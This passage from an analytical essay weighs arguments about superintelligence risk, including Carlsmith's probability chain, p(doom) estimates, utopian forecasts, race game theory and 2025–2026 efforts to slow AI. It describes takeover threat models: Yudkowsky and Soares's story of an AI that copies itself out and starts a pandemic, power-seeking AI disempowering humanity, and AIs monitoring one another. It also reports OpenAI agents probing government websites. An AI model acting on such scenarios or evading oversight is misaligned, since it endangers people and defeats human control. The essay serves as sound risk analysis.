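A more promising objection is that the superintelligence would face other AIs. Kraus suggests that there could be billions of capable agents by then, and cheap models could search a suspect system's memory and messages for signs of malice. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that these agents would side with one another, because nobody would know how to align them either. They assume that alignment fails nearly everywhere. If developers align some systems and not others, it is much less clear who would win.

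For a 90 per cent chance that all three premises are true, each would need a probability of about 97 per cent, assuming they are equally likely. The objections make 97 per cent hard to defend, though they don't refute any of the premises.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a more cautious estimate while working at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some powerful skill, such as science or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. He breaks the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

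| Step | Probability | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable price | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive ones that would seek power | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
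| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That includes a future in which people survive for millennia but have no say in it. The 5 per cent estimate therefore covers more than extinction, although people sometimes quote it as the probability of extinction alone.

Carlsmith's estimate also includes a 35 per cent chance that nobody can build the systems by 2070. Assuming that people will build them removes that step and raises the estimate to about 8 per cent. It might be higher still for a true superintelligence, since the systems Carlsmith considers only have to be superhuman at some things.

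In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the separate steps. Moderate changes to his original figures would be enough, since raising both of the 40 per cent steps to 60 per cent brings the total to 11.6 per cent.

### Many routes and vivid stories

Yudkowsky calls one way of misusing such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy", and Carlsmith discusses the danger himself. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so the answer can depend on how finely they divide the argument. Someone who gives every step 80 per cent gets 26 per cent with six steps and 11 per cent with ten, even if both versions describe the same event. People also find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, people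 would know a great deal that they don't know now, and much of it would be bad news.

A chain also describes only one route to catastrophe. Suppose there are five independent routes, each with a probability of 3 per cent. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14 per cent. For this reason, Carlsmith calls his own figure a lower bound, and says he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his steps. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort many ways AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans, and present them as possibilities that people can work to avoid.

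Stories tend to cause the opposite mistake. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and a break in relations to follow, and this group gave the higher probability. The invasion made the break easier to imagine, but a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

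Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters on a story in which an AI named Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and covers the Earth with power plants. Kraus objects that nobody in the story tests Sable seriously, even though it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, and that nobody suspects an AI of causing the pandemic. When a real AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, outside evaluators had spent eleven weeks at the company that made the AI.

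The book's argument doesn't depend on the details of Sable's plan, however. A novice who plays Stockfish can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move, and Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is predictable in the same way. This is a reasonable defence of using an illustrative story, but it works only if nearly every course of events leads to the same outcome, as in the chess game. The objections to the three premises dispute that condition.

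Carlsmith still has a doubt about his own argument after doing the arithmetic, because it feels to him like "a very specific way things could go" and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He adds that most of the people he discusses AI with are already worried about it.

Multiplication is still the right way to combine the probabilities of events that all have to happen, but it can also lead to a higher estimate of risk. If twenty developers each had an independent 2 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one of them would lose control is 33 per cent. It is sensible to estimate the risk in several ways, including by estimating the chance of survival, and to distrust any figure that changes a lot with the wording.

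### Current estimates

People who work on AI call their estimate of the probability of an AI disaster "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The highest estimate Axios lists is 99.99 per cent, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

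In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade, though he judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave 1 to 40 per cent as an example of a takeover risk that is high but not extremely high.

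| Who | What would happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response | Over 90% |
| Hubinger | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover within three years | "High risk" |
| MacAskill | AI takeover | Perhaps 1–40% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Over 10% |
| Redwood Research | Extinction, if misaligned AIs take over | About 25% |

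Christiano's statement is hard to compare with Hubinger's, although it sounds more alarming, because a takeover need not kill everyone. Someone who gave takeover a 40 per cent chance and accepted Redwood Research's 25 per cent chance of extinction given a takeover would put extinction by that route at 10 per cent. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano put the chance of takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most people would die because of it at 11 per cent.

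Differences in values explain little of the disagreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, the optimists and pessimists mostly differed in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. Yampolskiy and LeCun, for instance, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. But Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance after a failure, while LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as they have for earlier technologies. More evidence could in principle narrow this kind of disagreement, but evidence about whether people can recover from a failure may come too late to be useful.

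### The case for utopia

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who also warns about AI's dangers, wrote the best-known optimistic account, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works many times as fast as a person. He predicts that such AI could achieve in five to ten years the progress in biology and medicine that would otherwise take fifty to a hundred. It might prevent or cure nearly all infectious diseases and most cancers, and eventually double the human lifespan.

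He reasons that a small number of discoveries drive much of the progress in biology and that the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that talent is scarce. Some discoveries also come long after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. More and better researchers might have seen the possibility sooner.

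Amodei is less sure about everything else. He thinks AI could help poor countries grow quickly but is not confident that it will, and he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy. Amadori and colleagues quote his hope that democracies could turn a lead in AI into a lasting advantage over autocracies. The peaceful, democratic future he hopes for therefore depends on democracies getting ahead in AI and behaving well.

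Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) assumes that the development of superintelligent AI has gone well. In his "solved world", technology is as advanced as it can be and society is well run, so nobody needs to work. Bostrom asks what people would do with their lives. Many activities outside work would lose their point too, because a pill could replace exercise and a machine might be better at bringing up someone's children. He finds some answers, including pleasure, beauty and challenges that people set themselves. The book doesn't try to show that a solved world is likely.

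Amodei and Bostrom wrote the most prominent utopian works, but neither claims that superintelligence must lead to utopia. Amodei thinks a much better world is possible if people make the right choices, and Bostrom asks whether people would enjoy living in such a world.

### From intelligence to abundance

Amodei accepts that cells and animals grow at their own speed and that trials on people take time. He expects better drugs to make trials shorter, because much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. More effective drugs do need smaller trials. The number of patients required is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. But a smaller trial is not always quicker. To find out whether a pill taken at fifty prevents dementia at seventy, researchers have to wait twenty years or find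 an early sign that reliably predicts the disease.

New technology also spreads slowly. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of electricity, which made little difference to productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Many factory owners just replaced their steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came when they rearranged whole factories around the flow of production, which required new buildings, different training and new ways of organising work.

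Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it. An employee can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, and hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots within about three years, much faster than electricity spread. But a hospital that wants to reorganise itself around AI has to change its records, staffing and legal responsibilities. A superintelligence could plan that reorganisation very well, but doctors, insurers and courts would still have to agree to it.

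Some problems persist although people already know how to reduce them. A bed net treated with insecticide costs a few dollars, yet malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in Africa. A better vaccine would help, but it would have to reach remote villages, and somebody would have to pay for it when patients can't.

The outcome would also depend on who owns the gains. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, and workers receive 60 of them as wages. AI triples output to 300, but it does so much of the work that wages fall to a tenth of the total. Workers now receive 30 units, half as much as before. A transfer of 30 units, only 10 per cent of output, would make up their loss. This would be far easier to afford than most existing welfare states, but the owners of the AI might have the political power to refuse it.

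AI's measured effect on the economy is still small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated in November that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3 per cent so far, or about 0.6 per cent including the accompanying stock market boom. Much of the spending goes on imported equipment, which doesn't count as American output. Furman called the evidence that AI is making workers more productive "debatable and not large".

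These figures mostly measure the cost of building AI rather than what it produces. They can't rule out large gains later, and they don't include superintelligence, because none exists. But AI had no dramatic effect on the productivity of the world's largest economy in the same year that it solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. One would expect this if most of the work of turning intelligence into wealth happens outside the AI.

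### Between the two endings

People could lose influence without any AI attacking them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI fills more of these roles, leaders have less reason to listen when people complain. Each replacement might be sensible, and most people might get richer for a while. But they might not discover how little say they had left until their interests conflicted with those of the AI's owners or with the AI's own goals. Amadori and colleagues count this gradual loss of control among the routes to extinction, but it could also stop well short of that.

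Power could also end up with a small group of people. In what Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine", the first country or company to build superintelligence uses it to gain a decisive military lead and keep it. Unlike the extinction argument, this scenario requires the AI to obey its owners, so better alignment would not prevent it and might make it easier. LeCun doubts that one group could stay ahead, because breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry. That has been true of most AI research so far, but it might change if AI did the research in secret and each advance sped up the next.

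Another possibility is a series of disasters that people recover from. Carlsmith gives about a 13.5 per cent chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage, and a 60 per cent chance that, if it does, people are not permanently disempowered. A recoverable disaster is therefore more likely on his estimates than permanent disempowerment, at about 8 per cent against 5.4 per cent. A trillion dollars is around six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but far less than that of Covid, which one estimate put at $16 trillion for the United States alone. Richards and colleagues say that a flawed AI of modest intelligence could kill millions of people if someone connected it to nuclear weapons. Repeated disasters might frighten governments into better safety rules, though people can also get used to them.

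Or superintelligence might bring a large but fairly ordinary technological change, as electricity and cars did. It could cure some cancers and put millions of people out of work, but leave governments, borders and most daily routines much as they were. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something like this of advanced AI, though they don't claim to see beyond the next few decades. They also warn that social effects are harder to predict than technical ones. They write that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was very accurate about AI's abilities but mostly wrong about their effects on society, as Kokotajlo has acknowledged.

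These outcomes can overlap or follow one another. A country might cure Alzheimer's disease while a handful of companies gradually took over its politics. A world that recovered from a disaster in 2035 could still suffer an unrecoverable one in 2050.

### Acting on an uncertain risk

An outcome can be worth preventing even if it probably won't happen. Few houses burn down, but most owners insure theirs and keep petrol away from the boiler. With 8.3 billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 9 per cent would save 83 million lives on average, not counting anyone born later.

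Richards and colleagues think this kind of reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven justifies believing in God however unlikely God's existence is. If the stakes are infinite, any probability above zero seems to justify any sacrifice. They point out that people don't live this way. Governments, for example, spend relatively little on preventing an asteroid strike that could wipe out humanity, because such a strike is so unlikely.

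The comparison with asteroids is weaker when the two risks are estimated. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that the chance of an asteroid causing an existential catastrophe in the next century was about one in a million. Carlsmith's original 5 per cent is 50,000 times as high. His figure is a rough personal judgement, whereas astronomers have tracked most of the large asteroids that come near the Earth, but even if it were a hundred times too high, AI would still be much more dangerous than asteroids. Concern about AI doesn't depend on infinite stakes either, since the deaths of everyone now alive would be enough to justify it. Richards and colleagues are more convincing when they say that attention and money are limited, and that work on manipulation or autonomous weapons would help against present harms as well as extreme ones.

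Treating doom as nearly certain can make people less willing to act. MacAskill recalls trying to persuade a wealthy person to fund AI safety research. This person already took the risk of AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled the field's charitable funding. But they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development altogether, were sure this would never happen, and were annoyed to hear about it again.

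## Whether it has to be built at all

The donor MacAskill tried to persuade was sure that nobody would ever stop AI development, and some of the people building AI have said nearly the same. In their 2023 plan for governing superintelligence, Altman and two other OpenAI co-founders wrote that stopping its creation would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They said that the benefits were tremendous, the cost was falling every year, more and more groups were trying to build it, and superintelligence was "inherently part of the technological path we are on".

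These reasons mix three claims that need different evidence. One is that technology follows its own path whatever people want. Another is that people eventually build anything that is possible and useful. The last is that competition forces every developer to continue, even if all of them would rather stop.

### A path of its own

Historians call the first claim technological determinism, and Kurzweil holds a strong form of it. He accepts that each technology improves quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but argues that a new one then takes over and improves faster, so overall progress stays exponential. Fisher and Severini describe how he extends this pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and calls the Singularity our "destiny".

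There is decent evidence for a more modest claim, that an invention rarely depends on one particular inventor. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Inventors often reach the same idea independently once the parts are available, so if Altman had gone into another business, somebody else would probably have built something like ChatGPT. However, Bell and Gray both had backers who hoped to make money, so their story doesn't show that the telephone would have appeared if nobody had wanted one or if governments had forbidden it.

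Chips improved steadily for decades because companies kept spending enormous sums on them, a cause that the smooth curve of progress doesn't show. Sceptics can also trust curves too much. Theodore Modis, who has argued with Kurzweil for years, fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of the population. Internet use in the United States is now around 92 per cent.

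### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a more careful version of the second claim. He conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular devices, so it doesn't imply that people who can cross the Atlantic by aeroplane will also do it by airship. It covers only capabilities that are possible, so nobody can use it to show that superintelligence is possible. It also depends on research not ending for good, as it might after a war or a collapse.

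It is plausible that superintelligent AI will be built eventually, in the very long run. Over thousands of years, some country or group will probably have both the means and the motive to build almost anything useful. The claim would be false if the world kept doing science but permanently banned one branch of it, but no government has ever lasted long enough to enforce such a ban.

But the conjecture gives no date, so it is a poor guide to policy. If a treaty prevented superintelligence for two hundred years, the conjecture could still be true, and everyone now alive would have died without seeing superintelligence. Bostrom recommends trying to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. That advice makes sense only if people can delay a technology. Fisher and Severini also count him as more cautious than Vinge, because he treats a posthuman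 future as likely rather than certain.

### The race

Competition is the most serious of the three arguments, because it can apply even if every developer is frightened. Suppose two rivals, A and B, which could be companies or countries, each choose whether to hold back from building superintelligence or race to build it. In each cell below, the first number is how good the result is for A and the second is how good it is for B.

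| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. They both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 6 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

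Verification can change the result. Suppose inspectors detect half of all secret attempts early enough for the other side to catch up, so that both end up with 2. A cheat then gets 8 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 5, which is worse than the 6 from holding back. If q is the chance of being caught in time, cheating yields an average of 8 − 6q. That is less than 6 once q is above one third, so inspection can be far from perfect and still make holding back the better choice.

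The incentive to race can also change if the rivals see the prize differently. Suppose they believe that a race could end in a disaster worth −20 to each of them, with a 10 per cent chance if one races and 25 per cent if both do, because two racers cut more corners. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 20, or 5.2. The table gives A's result in each version.

| | Both hold back | Only A races | Only B races | Both race |
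|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original race | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Inspectors catch half | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Risk of disaster | 6 | 5.2 | −2 | −3.5 |

With inspectors, A should hold back if it expects B to do so, but race if it expects B to race. Its choice then depends largely on whether it trusts B. With the risk of disaster, A should hold back whatever B does, because joining the race makes disaster more likely and winning isn't worth enough to make up for that. Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued similarly in a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, that a race towards something that may kill the winner is not an ordinary arms race.

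Both sides have to see the danger, though. If B puts the chance of disaster at only 1 per cent when it races alone, racing alone looks worth about 7.7 to B, so it will race while A holds back. A similar obstacle exists in practice. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, President Trump thinks fears of AI are overblown. In September he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. But a country with a large lead can slow down more easily than one only just ahead.

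How often inspectors must catch an attempt also depends on how much holding back is worth. Newport argues that restraining OpenAI and Anthropic would leave most other AI research free to continue, and that even language-model companies could concentrate on useful products. If he is right, holding back might be worth 7.5 instead of 6, and inspectors would need to catch only one attempt in twelve. But it is hard to tell where useful products end and the pursuit of superintelligence begins, since a better coding agent is both a product and a tool for AI research.

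OpenAI's 2023 plan outlined a verification scheme in which an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, could track computing power and energy use. The plan also suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast AI's abilities grow each year. If inspectors could enforce a limit like that, they could presumably enforce a limit of zero. A stricter limit would give people more reason to cheat, but if the agency would work, it is hard to believe that stopping is close to impossible.

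### Whom the story serves

Some critics see claims of inevitability as a way to win an argument about power. O'Sullivan writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that when executives say nobody can stop progress, "what they mean is, you can't stop us." O'Sullivan argues that the story benefits the companies that tell it. They can say that superintelligence is coming anyway and might kill everyone, so the public needs responsible people to build it first. They can then say that those people need huge investments, light regulation and control over the important decisions.

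O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, finds the usual forecast of five to twenty years suspiciously convenient, because it is near enough to justify spending money now but too far off for anyone to have to answer for it yet. He says the money draws researchers away from other kinds of AI, and governments put off regulation for fear of handicapping their companies. He adds that attention to future machines distracts people from present harms, such as software that times warehouse workers' movements and bathroom breaks.

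O'Sullivan also cites the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. O'Sullivan concludes that it was all about profit, but the evidence doesn't show that, since employees who owned shares may also have admired Altman. Still, the episode is a good reason to doubt that a company's internal safeguards will hold when its investors and staff want to keep building.

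Fisher and Severini also object that forecasts draw their certainty from earlier forecasts. In his 2014 book, Bostrom rejects Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relies on surveys of experts instead. But about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators, at a time when ideas about the Singularity were common among AI researchers. Fisher and Severini therefore think it likely that the surveys repeated the same ideas and gave them scientific credibility. This is plausible, though they have no direct evidence of why respondents answered as they did. The objection applies less well to recent panels, which include economists and superforecasters.

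A forecast can be right even if the person making it has an interest in it, so it should be judged on the evidence. In recent years most experts' predicted dates for human-level AI have moved closer, contrary to O'Sullivan's claim that the date keeps slipping into the future. Many people with no commercial interest in very advanced AI also expect it.

A speaker's financial interest in a forecast matters more when the forecast is about what the speaker will do. The head of an AI company who says "superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does" can help bring it about by ordering another data centre, unlike an umbrella seller who predicts rain. The claim is partly a statement of the speaker's own plans, so listeners shouldn't treat it as a prediction about something outside the speaker's control.

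Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help make it so. Fisher and Severini suggest that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. In the race with inspectors, for example, both sides prefer to hold back together, but either will race if it is convinced the other will. Newport blames a similar belief for the summer's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thinks OpenAI ran reckless experiments because its staff saw the hacking test as a milestone on the way to superintelligence, though he allows that the company's plans to go public may also have played a part.

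### Technologies people gave up

Grace's essay lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or abandoned without a world government, including nuclear power, geoengineering and some kinds of human genetic engineering. Each case had its own causes, and some are much better comparisons with AI than others.

Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and a Chinese team cloned monkeys in 2018. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned person. Dozens of countries, including rivals, forbid human cloning. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two babies, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. But few people want a clone, and a country that allowed cloning would gain no advantage over its neighbours for decades, if ever.

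Biological weapons are a more worrying comparison. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons came into force in 1975, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the government blamed bad meat. Most countries still kept to the treaty, probably in part because germs are hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them.

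Supersonic airliners failed mostly because they lost money. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only fourteen entered service. The United States cancelled its own supersonic airliner in 1971 and soon banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, and companies are trying again. So even a technology that people gave up can come back when engineers think they can make it cheaper or quieter.

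A country can give up nuclear power even if others keep building it. Austrians narrowly voted in 1978 against switching on a finished nuclear power station, and it never ran. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while China has built dozens. But refusing to build superintelligence would give a country little protection if a neighbour built one that nobody could control.

The hydrogen bomb is the best example of a weapon built because of a race, despite people's doubts. In 1949 a committee of leading scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government not to develop it. Truman ordered the work to go ahead a few months later, largely for fear that the Soviet Union would get there first. The Americans tested a bomb in 1952 and the Soviets tested a comparable one in 1955. An earlier agreement to limit bombing from the air also failed to last. In 1899 governments meeting at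 The Hague promised not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, which was an easy promise to make because balloons were poor bombers. Most of the major powers began bombing from the air once aeroplanes could do it well.

| Technology | Cost to develop | Easy to hide? | Military value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Low | Fairly | Almost none | Restraint has held |
| Biological weapons | Moderate | Yes | Doubtful | Mostly held, with large-scale cheating |
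| Supersonic airliners | High | No | Little | Abandoned, may return |
| Nuclear power | High | No | Mostly indirect | Held in some countries |
| Hydrogen bomb | Very high | Tests, no | Very high | Built by both rivals |
| Leading AI systems | Very high, but falling | Large data centres, no | High | Undecided |

AI is most like the hydrogen bomb in its military value, which makes restraint harder. But it is also expensive and hard to hide, like nuclear power, and that helps. A large AI data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and very few factories can make the chips inside it.

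Superintelligence differs from the hydrogen bomb in two ways that matter as much as anything in the table. An unfinished hydrogen bomb is worthless, but developers can sell each improvement in AI along the way, so they may never reach an obvious place to stop. On the other hand, Truman could be confident that a hydrogen bomb would not choose its own targets. A government that doubted it could control a superintelligence would have less reason to want one.

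### Attempts to slow down in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It drew an unusual mix of supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, but it is not binding, and the leading companies carried on with their work. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, promising to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The call set no deadlines or common limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Neither document does much to change what a developer gains by racing.

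On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to the legal publication Lawfare. This is strong evidence that a government can stop a leading AI company when it chooses to. However, keeping customers from using existing models is different from preventing research on new ones. Anthropic later published loss figures that include an unreleased model from August.

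Companies can also stop, at least briefly. OpenAI halted training of its latest models in July, after the Hugging Face attack, and again in September, after its agents behaved in unexpected ways on government websites. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources into safety. OpenAI said in September that it would resume only with additional safeguards and that it expected to pause again. By late November it was publishing results from a new internal model, so the pause apparently lasted two months at most.

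Promises to stop unilaterally have proved fragile. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Critics took this as a sign of bad faith. The original race model would also predict it of any company that doubts its rivals will follow, because a company that stops alone gets a payoff of zero.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed deliberately limiting AI's abilities relative to those of people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman supported Pachocki's idea of using perplexity as the measure.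 They also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to say so.

Both had signed the 2023 plan that described stopping the development of superintelligence as difficult and risky. Someone could refuse to build superintelligence and expect a rival to build it without contradicting themselves, but there would be little point in asking every rival to promise not to build it unless the promise might work.

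The proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair to the proposal as it stands, but a limit that moves only when a company proves its safeguards adequate would still be a limit if somebody independent judged the proof. Kaplan replied for Anthropic that he was eager to work on shared measures and that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Two of the strongest competitors now say they want an agreement, which would have been hard to predict from the simple picture of a race.

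American competition law may make it harder for AI companies to agree on a slowdown. In September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive had already asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. The suit may fail, but the worry is reasonable, since an agreement to delay better products can look much like an agreement to restrict supply. A government that wanted a slowdown could avoid this problem by imposing the limits itself.

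Limits in one country would not end the race between countries. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They also planned talks for November, which the White House named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement and the planned talks are some way from a treaty, and Trump ruled out a slowdown the same week, but they are evidence against the assumption that the two governments are too hostile to discuss the subject.

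### Why restraint may expire

Any limit would also have to keep working as training takes less computing power. The computing power used to train a model is the easiest thing for an inspector to measure. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a rule that Trump revoked in 2025. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) cites Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Biden's threshold would not have required Anthropic to report those models.

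A fixed cap on computing restricts developers less as algorithms improve. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, then after four years a developer can stay under the cap and build a system that would take 81 times the cap to build today. To keep out the same systems, regulators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. A cap of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^21 after ten years. A good AI chip today does roughly a thousand trillion operations a second, so a single chip could do that many in about twenty days.

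Nobody could inspect every such chip. If inspectors went from catching half of all secret attempts to catching a fifth, the value of cheating in the race would rise from 5 to 6.8, and holding back would no longer be the better choice. More groups could also afford to try. An agreement between five companies and two governments might work while only they can build the system but collapse once thousands of others can.

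The rate may be lower than this suggests, since a ban on the largest experiments should also slow the search for better algorithms. Even if someone could train a dangerous model with few chips, they would still need a great many to run a million copies of it. Governments could watch the large data centres even if they missed the training.

If a ban held for only ten years, its value would depend on what researchers could learn in that time. They might find reliable ways to predict from a network's weights what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. But they would have to learn this from weaker models, and people disagree about how much of what they learned would apply to a superintelligence.
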